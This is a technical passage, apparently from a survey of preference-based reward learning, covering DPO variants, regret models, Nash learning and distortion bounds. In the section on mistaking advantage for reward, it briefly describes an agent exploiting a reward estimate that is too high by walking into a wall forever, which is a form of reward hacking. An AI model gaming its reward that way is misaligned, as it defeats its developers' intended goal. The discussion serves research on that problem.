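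Some researchers avoid the conflict by defining the best policy as the one that wins most often. The 60/40 policy is an improvement by that definition, but a developer who adopts the definition can no longer expect to get the policy that reward labels would have produced.

### What a correct ranking guarantees

When a policy chooses its answers directly, a wrong link function does less damage. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that the estimated reward $\hat r$ only has to rank the answers correctly for training to improve on the reference policy. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the change in average true reward is

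$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(r,\, e^{\hat r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r/\beta}\big]}$$

If $\hat r$ ranks the answers correctly, better answers get larger multipliers. The covariance is then positive, and the average reward rises.

The theorem requires that the answers are not all equally good and that the reference policy gives each one a nonzero probability. To get a correct ranking from comparisons, the researchers also assume that raters choose the better answer more than half the time and that every pair of answers can appear in the data. The result assumes unlimited data.

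The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the true rewards of the egg answers are 2, 1 and 0 and the estimates are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average reward rises from 1 to only 1.07, while the correct estimates would have raised it to 1.58. The guarantee also doesn't account for the KL penalty. If the estimate for A is very large, the policy gives A every time, which has a higher average reward than the reference policy but a lower score on the KL-regularised objective, 0.90 against 1.00. The estimate must also rank the options that the policy chooses between. A correct ranking of the three answers doesn't show whether to use memory or the unreliable website.

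Nishimori and colleagues use the theorem to justify a different loss function for raters who make random mistakes. A loss $\ell(z)$ on the reward gap $z$ is *symmetric* if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same number $K$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements are the wrong way round, the average loss on a comparison becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

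This loss has its minimum in the same place as the loss without mistakes, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The developer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. The usual logistic loss is not symmetric, so mistakes shift its minimum, as in the misclick example.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on two preference datasets and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. When they reversed 40% of the judgements in the UltraFeedback dataset, the model's answers won 60.7% of comparisons after training with a symmetric loss and 55.5% after training with DPO. With no reversals, the figures were 63.3% and 60.3%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with 40% reversed, they were 82.1% and 79.6%.

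A symmetric loss provides this robustness but doesn't recover the sizes of the reward gaps. If an answer wins even a slim majority of its comparisons, the loss never rises as the estimated gap widens, so the estimate doesn't show how large the majority was. The logistic loss does estimate the probability of each choice, and a developer who knows the link can calculate the gaps from those probabilities.

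### How often and how much

The ranking theorem applies to one prompt at a time. A policy that could set its answer to each prompt independently would improve on all of them. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. The developer then needs to know which improvement matters more.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves (Theorem 4.1) that no algorithm that sees only ordinal comparisons, however many, can always select the available model that the developer would most prefer. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the models behave identically except when someone asks about a drug dose or requests a poem. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, and Model 2 writes the better poem. A developer who cares more about doses prefers Model 1, while one who cares more about poems prefers Model 2. Both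 developers agree on which dose answer and which poem are better, so they provide identical comparisons. The algorithm therefore selects the same model for both, and one developer doesn't get the model they prefer.

If a third model had both the better dose and the better poem, the algorithm could select it and satisfy everyone. One experiment tracked the DPO loss on 100 held-out prompts to check whether real training involves trade-offs. The average loss fell during training, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Trade-offs would produce this pattern, although ordinary overfitting could also explain some of the increases.

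The theorem assumes that each comparison correctly identifies the better answer, but real comparisons are noisy. This is a valid defence of Bradley–Terry if the model is true, because the noise then reveals the reward gaps on both prompts in the same units, and the developer can add them.

The paper gives an example with two comparisons. In one, the worse answer has an obvious spelling error. In the other, it contains dangerous medical advice. Raters will reject both nearly every time, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives both errors about the same penalty. If the true penalty for the spelling error were only 0.2 points, the model would predict that raters choose the misspelt answer 45% of the time, far more often than we would expect from attentive raters. People seem to choose the better answer more often when the difference is easy to see, even if it is unimportant.

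More comparisons would not solve this problem. They would measure the share of wins more precisely, but the share is the wrong quantity.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

The researchers measured importance directly by asking raters how much of a fixed total budget they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters made more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogue dataset. This reportedly took 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. In one pair with a high value, 6.34 after rescaling, the question was about common data structures and the worse answer was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and one was simply more formal and informative.

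These amounts are labels for the difference between two answers. To train on them, the researchers use REBEL's squared-error loss, but replace the difference between two scores with the human's amount and the current policy with a fixed reference policy. They call this method cardinal DPO.

One of their experiments directly tests the problem the theorem describes. Labellers compared answers to three prompts, gave their amounts, and then said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those prompts. Cardinal DPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. These percentages total more than 100% because either choice counts as right if the labeller is indifferent. The labellers may have reached their overall judgement by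 adding up the amounts they had just given, which would favour cardinal DPO.

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters. Cardinal DPO trained on the differences between the reward model's scores, and DPO trained only on which score was higher. Cardinal DPO improved average reward over the starting model by 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the simulated rater always chose the higher-scoring response, so its choices gave DPO less information than those of Bradley–Terry raters would have.

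Finally, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human data. The table shows how often each method produced the preferred answer on held-out comparisons and how often it beat GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
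| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO got about as many comparisons right overall, but more of the important ones and fewer of the stylistic ones. This trade-off is desirable if the amounts are accurate. However, the improvements are small, and both methods stayed below 50% on differences of substance. The Arena-Hard result is more than 50% higher in relative terms, but from a very low base.

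The paper also treats the distribution of the labellers' amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model itself, since it is more sharply peaked than the logistic curve. This doesn't follow, because the model only describes how choices vary for a given reward gap. It doesn't restrict how many pairs in a dataset have large or small gaps.

They also found that a model trained on amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This shows that labellers' amounts contain some information. But some of the difference may come from the units, because one model was trained to predict money and the other to predict choices.

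No money changed hands, so labellers had no financial reason to be careful. The researchers divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes any overstatement by a constant factor. It would not correct the amounts if labellers overstated some kinds of improvement more than others, for example because paying for safety sounds responsible.

The method also assumes that labellers value five dollars exactly five times as much as one. That is reasonable for small sums, but a fixed budget limits how much worse they can rate a fatal error than a typing mistake. They can still express some difference in severity, which they can't do when they can only choose "left" or "right".

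### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Raters may also respond to something other than the reward in what they see. When they watch clips of an agent at work, researchers usually assume that they respond to the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead, which is how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best available ones. If nothing in the task depends on chance, the regret of a clip is

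$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy would still collect from that position.

Suppose an agent is walking to a goal five squares away and receives −1 for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so raters who respond to partial return would choose each one half the time. The best possible total from the start is −5. After the first clip the agent has three steps left, so the clip's regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. After the second it has seven left, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. With a logistic link on regret, raters would choose the first clip 98% of the time, which is far more plausible than an even split.

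In tasks that involve chance, regret depends on the quality of each decision, not on luck. It is the sum over steps of $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it has positive regret if buying the ticket was a bad bet.

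Knox and colleagues tested which description fits people better by teaching workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game. The player moves a van around a grid. Each move costs a small amount, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 50 people's comparisons of short clips, 1,812 in total.

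They then measured how well each model predicted choices outside its training data, using the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. Random guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62, and regret scored 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual choice. Regret predicts better, but it leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

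A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started. They evidently looked beyond the rewards in the clip, although the game may have encouraged this, since the researchers had taught everyone its rules and aim.

The two models also led to different policies when the researchers used them to learn a reward function. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both did so every time. However, the partial-return model did worse than moving at random without a second set of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its performance.

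One reason is that adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the difference in partial return between two clips of equal length. But in a task that the agent can end, the constant can change the best behaviour. If the reward per step changes from −1 to +1, the agent should avoid the goal instead of walking to it.

Regret changes along with the best policy, so comparisons based on it do reveal such a constant. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are optimal, even if raters never make mistakes. In the choice between memory and the unreliable website, a rater who judges decisions will prefer whichever action has the higher average reward, even when it happens to turn out badly, so the comparisons show which action is better. But the rater has to work that out first, so the method shifts the difficulty from the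 algorithm to the rater. Raters in the delivery game could easily recognise bad moves, although the best moves were hard to find. Judging decisions could be much harder in a task such as designing a bridge.

The distinction between reward and regret doesn't matter when raters compare complete answers to the same prompt and each answer ends the task. Both answers start from the same position and leave no further reward to earn, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction does apply to clips, robots and conversations with several turns.

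### Mistaking regret for reward

The standard method assumes that people judge by partial return. It fits a number to each step so that the sums explain their choices, and treats that number as the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge by regret instead, the number is the *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

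An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward will still learn the right behaviour. Its highest possible total is 0, which it gets only by taking a best action at every step. It learns faster than it would from the true reward, because the advantage immediately shows whether each action was a mistake. In the walking example, the true reward is −1 in every direction, while the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

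An estimated advantage is less safe, because the comparisons don't determine the constant added to every estimate. If all the estimates are 1.5 too high, walking into a wall scores +0.5 instead of the −1 it should score for wasting a step. The agent can then collect an unlimited total by walking into the wall for ever. If the estimates are too low, every step scores below zero, and the agent will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should keep going.

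In simulations on small grids, the researchers compared this approach with an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers had correctly predicted which would do better, based on whether the agent could gain by going in circles.

They describe two remedies. The developer can include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, which moves the constant towards its correct value. Or the agent can skip reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest estimated advantage, since a constant doesn't change which action that is.

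Another drawback of the exact advantage is that it depends on the environment as well as the goal. If a road on the van's usual route closes, optimising the true reward still finds the best detour, but the old advantage function penalises that detour because taking it used to be a mistake. Step-by-step reward labels would not have this problem.

Knox and colleagues suggest that developers of chatbots may have been learning advantages without knowing it. Developers have typically trained the model to maximise the score of each response separately, even though a conversation usually has several turns. This is correct if the score is an advantage, because the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, but if the score is a reward, it ignores the later turns. The training program is the same in both cases. Which interpretation is right depends on whether raters think about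 later turns when they compare two responses, which Knox and colleagues do not test on conversations.

### Methods built on regret

Contrastive Preference Learning, which Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy on regret without estimating a reward. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, describe how it works. Suppose the best policy is the one that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$. This is much like the KL-regularised objective with a uniform reference policy, and it gives a similar formula:

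$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The advantage of an action is therefore just the logarithm of how often the best policy takes it. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t^1 \mid s_t^1) - \sum_t \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t^2 \mid s_t^2)\Big)$$

As in DPO, the method then replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. If each clip is a single action from the same starting state, the method is the same as DPO with a uniform reference policy.

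It also shares DPO's weakness that the policy can move probability to actions that appear in neither clip. To limit this, Hejna and colleagues give the losing clip less weight, which reduces the pressure to make its actions unlikely.

Cho and colleagues object that Contrastive Preference Learning evaluates every action as if the best policy would take over afterwards. Real datasets often mix clips from good and bad policies. Suppose a van turns into a side street that is the quickest way to its destination, but the driver is a beginner who will then get lost. Raters who expect this may prefer a clip of a different route. The method treats their choice as evidence against the turn, so it makes a correct action less likely.

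Their alternative, Policy-labeled Preference Learning, records which policy produced each clip and measures regret as $V^{*}(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the expected total if that policy carries on. If the best driver would arrive in 5 steps and the beginner will take 12, the turn has a regret of 7, all of it from the beginner's later mistakes. This adds a term to the training loss for how far the policy that made the clip will later depart from the best one. Cho and colleagues report that the method gives significantly better results on simulated control tasks with existing datasets, and that it also works when the agent collects new data as it learns.

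A developer can easily record the policy for clips that its own models generated, but may have no record of it for clips from elsewhere. The method also assumes that raters judge a clip by what its policy would have done next, but a rater who sees only the turn into the side street cannot know that the driver is a beginner.

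## When the comparisons come from people who disagree

Premise 1 fails when raters have different reward functions, even if every rater follows the assumed link function exactly. Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, and sometimes no single reward function could have produced the pooled choices. Even when one fits, it can rank the answers differently than the raters' average reward does.

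### Cycles and lopsided preferences

Suppose three judges rank three answers. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, a link function cannot represent a cycle, because A's reward would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. The fit predicts an even split for every pair, and the KL-regularised policy stays at the reference policy.

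A cycle at least shows up in the percentages, but some disagreements leave no trace. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 3 points and the other 40% prefer B to A by 10. The pooled share of choices for A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) = 0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.57$$

A wins, although B's average reward is higher by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$ points. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, a policy trained on the pooled choices produces A 57% of the time, while the best policy for average reward would produce it 10% of the time.

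This happens because the link function flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 3 points raises a person's probability of choosing the preferred option from 50% to 95%, and a preference of 10 points raises it to almost 100%. The second preference is more than three times as strong but has only about 10% more effect on the vote. If each point of reward instead moved the probability by 5 percentage points, A would win 65% of the choices in the first group and none in the second. A would then win 39% overall, so B would correctly come out ahead.

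A single judge's votes can give the wrong result for the same reason, but that judge can look at several answers together and weigh small gains against large losses. In this group, nobody holds both preferences, so nobody can weigh the 10 points against the 3. When each person makes one anonymous choice, the data also look the same as if everyone preferred A by 0.29 points.

### What a fit to pooled choices measures

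In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by *Borda count*, an answer's average chance of beating another. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

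The reason is that the likelihood is highest when, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a \succ b)$$

where $\hat r$ is the fitted reward and $p$ the pooled share of choices. The fit has to predict each answer's total wins correctly, but not the result for each pair. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher reward. By contrast, if people give numerical labels and a developer fits a reward model to them by least squares, it converges to the average label.

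The two can disagree even when the majority is right about every pair. In this example, five people always choose the answer they like better.

| Answer | Reward for each of three people | Reward for each of the other two | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average reward, and three of the five people prefer it to either alternative. But B beats C every time, which raises B's Borda count, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 0.3 points above A. A would have come first if the dataset had not included C, even though C is nobody's favourite.

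A's supporters could prevent this by lying. If all three claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and his co-authors warn that annotators have this incentive to lie whenever developers train on their pooled choices. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average rewards from such choices alone.

Disagreement doesn't harm the ranking if people's differences from the average are independent and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. That is plausible for random differences in taste, but not when some answers are more controversial than others. In one of the paper's examples, most users of a chatbot for college applicants have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot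 to mention the grant less, even though the few users who need it lose far more than the others gain.

Giving raters different instructions can produce the same kind of disagreement as using raters with different preferences. In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on both halves. They tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%.

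Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that raters disagreed or used different criteria. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution is useful when answers may be harmful, but it would serve students who need the Pell Grant poorly, because people also disagree about the answer that helps them.

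### How much average reward can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss in average utility. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and follows a Bradley–Terry model, choosing $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x) - u(y)))$, where the *sharpness* $\kappa$ (written $\beta$ in the paper) is the same for everyone. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method can achieve as little as half the best achievable average utility.

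The results depend on the quantity

$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.3. The table compares methods with and without a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Nash learning, explained below, is a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because both fit the same rewards.

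| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one choice per person | At least $D$ | At least $D$ |
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF and DPO | More than $D$, at most $D^2$ (3.1 to 5.5 for $\kappa = 4.6$) | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

The upper bounds come from enclosing the logistic curve between straight lines. Let $L = 1/4$ be its slope at zero and $\ell = (\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac12)/\kappa$ its average slope out to the largest possible gap. Then for any two answers,

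$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \le \kappa\big(L\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\big)$$

where $U$ is the average utility. The right-hand side is linear, so it remains valid after averaging over people who disagree. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, $\pi^*$. So $L\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)$ is at least zero, and the distortion is at most $L/\ell$, which equals $D$. An answer with the highest Borda count only does well against the average opponent. The proof for RLHF has to go through that opponent and uses the inequality twice, which gives $D^2$.

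Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose choices contain no information about which answer is best, to show that no method can beat $D$. With $\kappa = 4.6$, suppose 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group's strong preference exactly balances the large group's weak one, so choices between any two answers split evenly. The special answer has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but a method can only guess which one it is, and with many answers the guess will almost always be wrong.

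Collecting several choices from each person could in principle identify the special answer. But a small change to the example makes that answer lose a narrow majority vote against every other answer. Most voting rules that people consider reasonable, including Borda and the Nash rule, do not select an answer that loses every comparison.

#### Why the choice of pairs matters

RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit if the answers that raters compared differ from those the policy can produce. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10. One person in 5,000 values answer B at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A's average utility is 500 times B's. But if raters nearly always compare A and B with C, both lose almost every time, and the majority's mild preference for A over B has little effect on the results. B wins 0.025% of its comparisons with C and A wins 0.022%, so the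 fitted reward is higher for B. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit keeps C rare in the trained policy too, so the trained policy chooses B over A.

This happens only if C appears in the data over 20,000 times as often as A or B while the reference policy hardly ever produces it, which is an extreme mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study the mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and describe it in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

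The distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if raters compare some pairs much more often than others. For example, suppose three equal groups with $\kappa = 5$ all value a first answer at 0.333. A second answer is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to the other two. It wins 51% of comparisons with the first, although its average utility is lower, at 0.325. Repeating this step gives a chain of answers in which each beats the one before, while average utility falls towards zero. If raters almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step, and RLHF picks the last and worst answer. This is a concern for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

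### Playing two policies against each other

When preferences form a cycle, no single answer is best, but a randomised policy can still win at least half the time against every other policy. Such a policy is called a *von Neumann winner*, and *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) shows that one always exists. It is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the payoff is the chance of winning the comparison. If both players choose it, neither can gain by switching.

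In the three-judge example, let the policy play A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against an opponent who always plays A, the policy gains when it plays C and loses by the same amount when it plays B, so it must have $c \ge b$ to avoid losing on average. For opponents who always play B or C, the conditions are $a \ge c$ and $b \ge a$ respectively. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the von Neumann winner plays each answer a third of the time.

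Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show how to look for such a policy with a language model. They first train a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. It can represent cycles because it doesn't give each answer a separate score. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it also doesn't depend on how often each pair appeared, unlike a reward model fitted to disagreeing raters. Each step of their algorithm, Nash-MD, then works as follows:

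1. The current policy writes one answer, and an opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy.
2. The preference model estimates the share of people who would prefer the current policy's answer.
3. The update makes that answer more likely if the share is above one half and less likely if it is below, after subtracting a KL penalty.

If the current policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C would win 62% of its comparisons with that policy, so training moves towards C. Once C is common, B starts winning, and then A. Training against the current policy alone can cycle like this without converging, but blending in the reference policy damps the cycling. Munos and colleagues prove that with exact updates, the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium of the penalised game after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. Wang and colleagues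 extend the game to tasks with many steps and show that if preferences depend only on the final state, each player can run a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm independently.

The equilibrium also responds more smoothly than RLHF to changes in the population. Suppose 36% of people share the first judge's ranking and 32% share each of the other two. A now has the highest Borda count, so RLHF with a weak KL penalty gives A almost every time, although 64% of people prefer C to A. The Nash policy without a penalty gives A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. If the second judge's ranking had the 36% share instead, RLHF would switch from A to B, while no probability in the Nash policy would change by more than 8 percentage points.

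In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons. The version trained against only the current policy won 49%, and the version trained against only the starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either approach is better, because the two depend on different learned models. A single language model judged the results, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well either approach serves people who disagree.

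The main objection to Nash learning is that the answer that wins comparisons need not have the highest average reward. This objection applies to any method that optimises for winning comparisons. In the example where 60% of people prefer A by 3 points and 40% prefer B by 10, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always gives A, and the average person gets 2.2 points less than they would from B. If each person's less preferred answer is worth 0, A is worth 1.8 on average and B is worth 4, a ratio of 2.2. That is within the distortion bound $D$, which is about 5 at this example's sharpness of 10. Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee when each person makes one choice, but the guarantee still permits a large loss.

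### Putting people's rewards on one scale

We can say that B has the higher average reward only if we assume that a point of reward means the same to everyone. A person's choices between gambles can show how the gaps between their own rewards compare, but not whether a point is worth more or less to them than to someone else.

Gölz and colleagues make the assumption by giving everyone the same range of utilities and the same sharpness. This treats consistency as strength of feeling, so a careful person who always picks the answer they like slightly better looks the same as someone who cares a great deal. For a single rater, a developer can correct for an unknown noise scale by adjusting $\beta$, but that doesn't work when the scale varies from person to person. Methods designed only to win comparisons need no common scale, because they aren't meant to maximise an average.

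Pooled reward labels do need a common scale. Suppose the 60% who prefer A give it 3 more points than B, as before, but the 40% who prefer B use a narrower part of the scale and record their 10-point preference as 2 points. The average label now favours A by $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1$ point. Least squares still recovers the average label, but this no longer equals the average reward.

A common correction is to rescale each person's labels to have the same spread. With only two answers, this makes everyone's preference the same size, so the labels become votes and A wins by 60 to 40. With more answers, the rescaled labels still show which gaps matter most to each person, but rescaling treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. That would be wrong for the Pell Grant, where some students could lose their chance of going to college and others would only read an irrelevant paragraph.

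Leaving the reward labels unadjusted gives more influence to people who report strong preferences. Siththaranjan and his co-authors think this would help in the Pell Grant case, but warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. People who know that a developer will average their labels can also exaggerate them. A measured reward such as minutes saved is harder to exaggerate and has the same units for everyone, although a minute may matter more to one person than to another.

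### Learning who is choosing, and how strongly

Many disagreements don't require a compromise, because a chatbot can give different people different answers. If the developer could tell each user's group from their settings, it could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%. The average reward, counting each person's less preferred answer as 0, would be 5.8, compared with 4 for giving everyone B. The developer also wouldn't need to put different people's rewards on a common scale, since everyone would get their favourite.

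Real groups overlap, and people within them still disagree. A user might be both a doctor and a parent, and training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies, with little data for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) learns a single policy instead. Its algorithm keeps a probability distribution over answers for each group and mixes the distributions of all the groups a user belongs to. Each user compares one pair of answers, and the result updates the distributions for all of their groups.

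With enough data, the policy's distortion in every group is at most $D$, measured against the best single distribution over answers for that group. The bound approaches 1 if nearly all members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it varies inversely with the size of the smallest group. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, $D$ is again the best possible guarantee.

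Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, whom they placed in six overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They treated the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison from each person in the training set. For each method they then calculated the distortion in whichever group it served worst:

| Policy | Distortion in the worst-served group |
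|---|---|
| Group-based learning | 1.08 |
| Every coffee equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| Group-based algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Training one policy for everyone raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than no training. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at held-out ratings, so groups chosen without those ratings might help less. They also used ratings as utilities, which assumes that one person's 4 out of 5 means the same as another's.

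Groups don't help if raters are anonymous, or if one answer has to serve everybody. The developer then needs some sign of how strongly each person feels. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons of the same options by the same person. Someone who prefers A by 3 points should choose B about once in 21 attempts, while someone who prefers B by 10 should choose A about once in 22,000, so a few dozen repeats would start to distinguish them. This works only if people judge afresh each time instead of remembering their last answer, and it is often hard for platforms to get repeated judgements from one user.

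In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) estimate the average preference from people's choices and how long each choice takes. They assume a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. Evidence accumulates faster when the preference is strong, so the 40% who prefer B by 10 points would tend to answer sooner than the 60% who prefer A by 3. The researchers prove that their estimate converges to the true average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. It also outperformed methods that use only choices on synthetic and real datasets. But response times can vary for reasons unrelated to preference, such as reading speed or the length of the answers, and an estimate that ignored these would understate the strength of a slow reader's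 preferences.

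## When the same judge scores one way and compares another

Premise 1 can fail even if everyone agrees, because a single judge may score answer A above answer B but choose B when comparing the two. Psychologists found decades ago that much of this inconsistency is systematic, because people weigh an option's features differently depending on the task. More data would average out careless errors, but not this systematic part. Labels and comparisons from the same person can therefore imply two different reward functions.

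### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Under utility theory, as under the shared-reward assumption, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

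The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but after 83% of those choices they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. They made the opposite reversal after only 6% of their long-shot choices. Students who reversed a choice of the safe bet had rated that preference as strongly as students who stuck to theirs, so indifference doesn't seem to explain the reversals.

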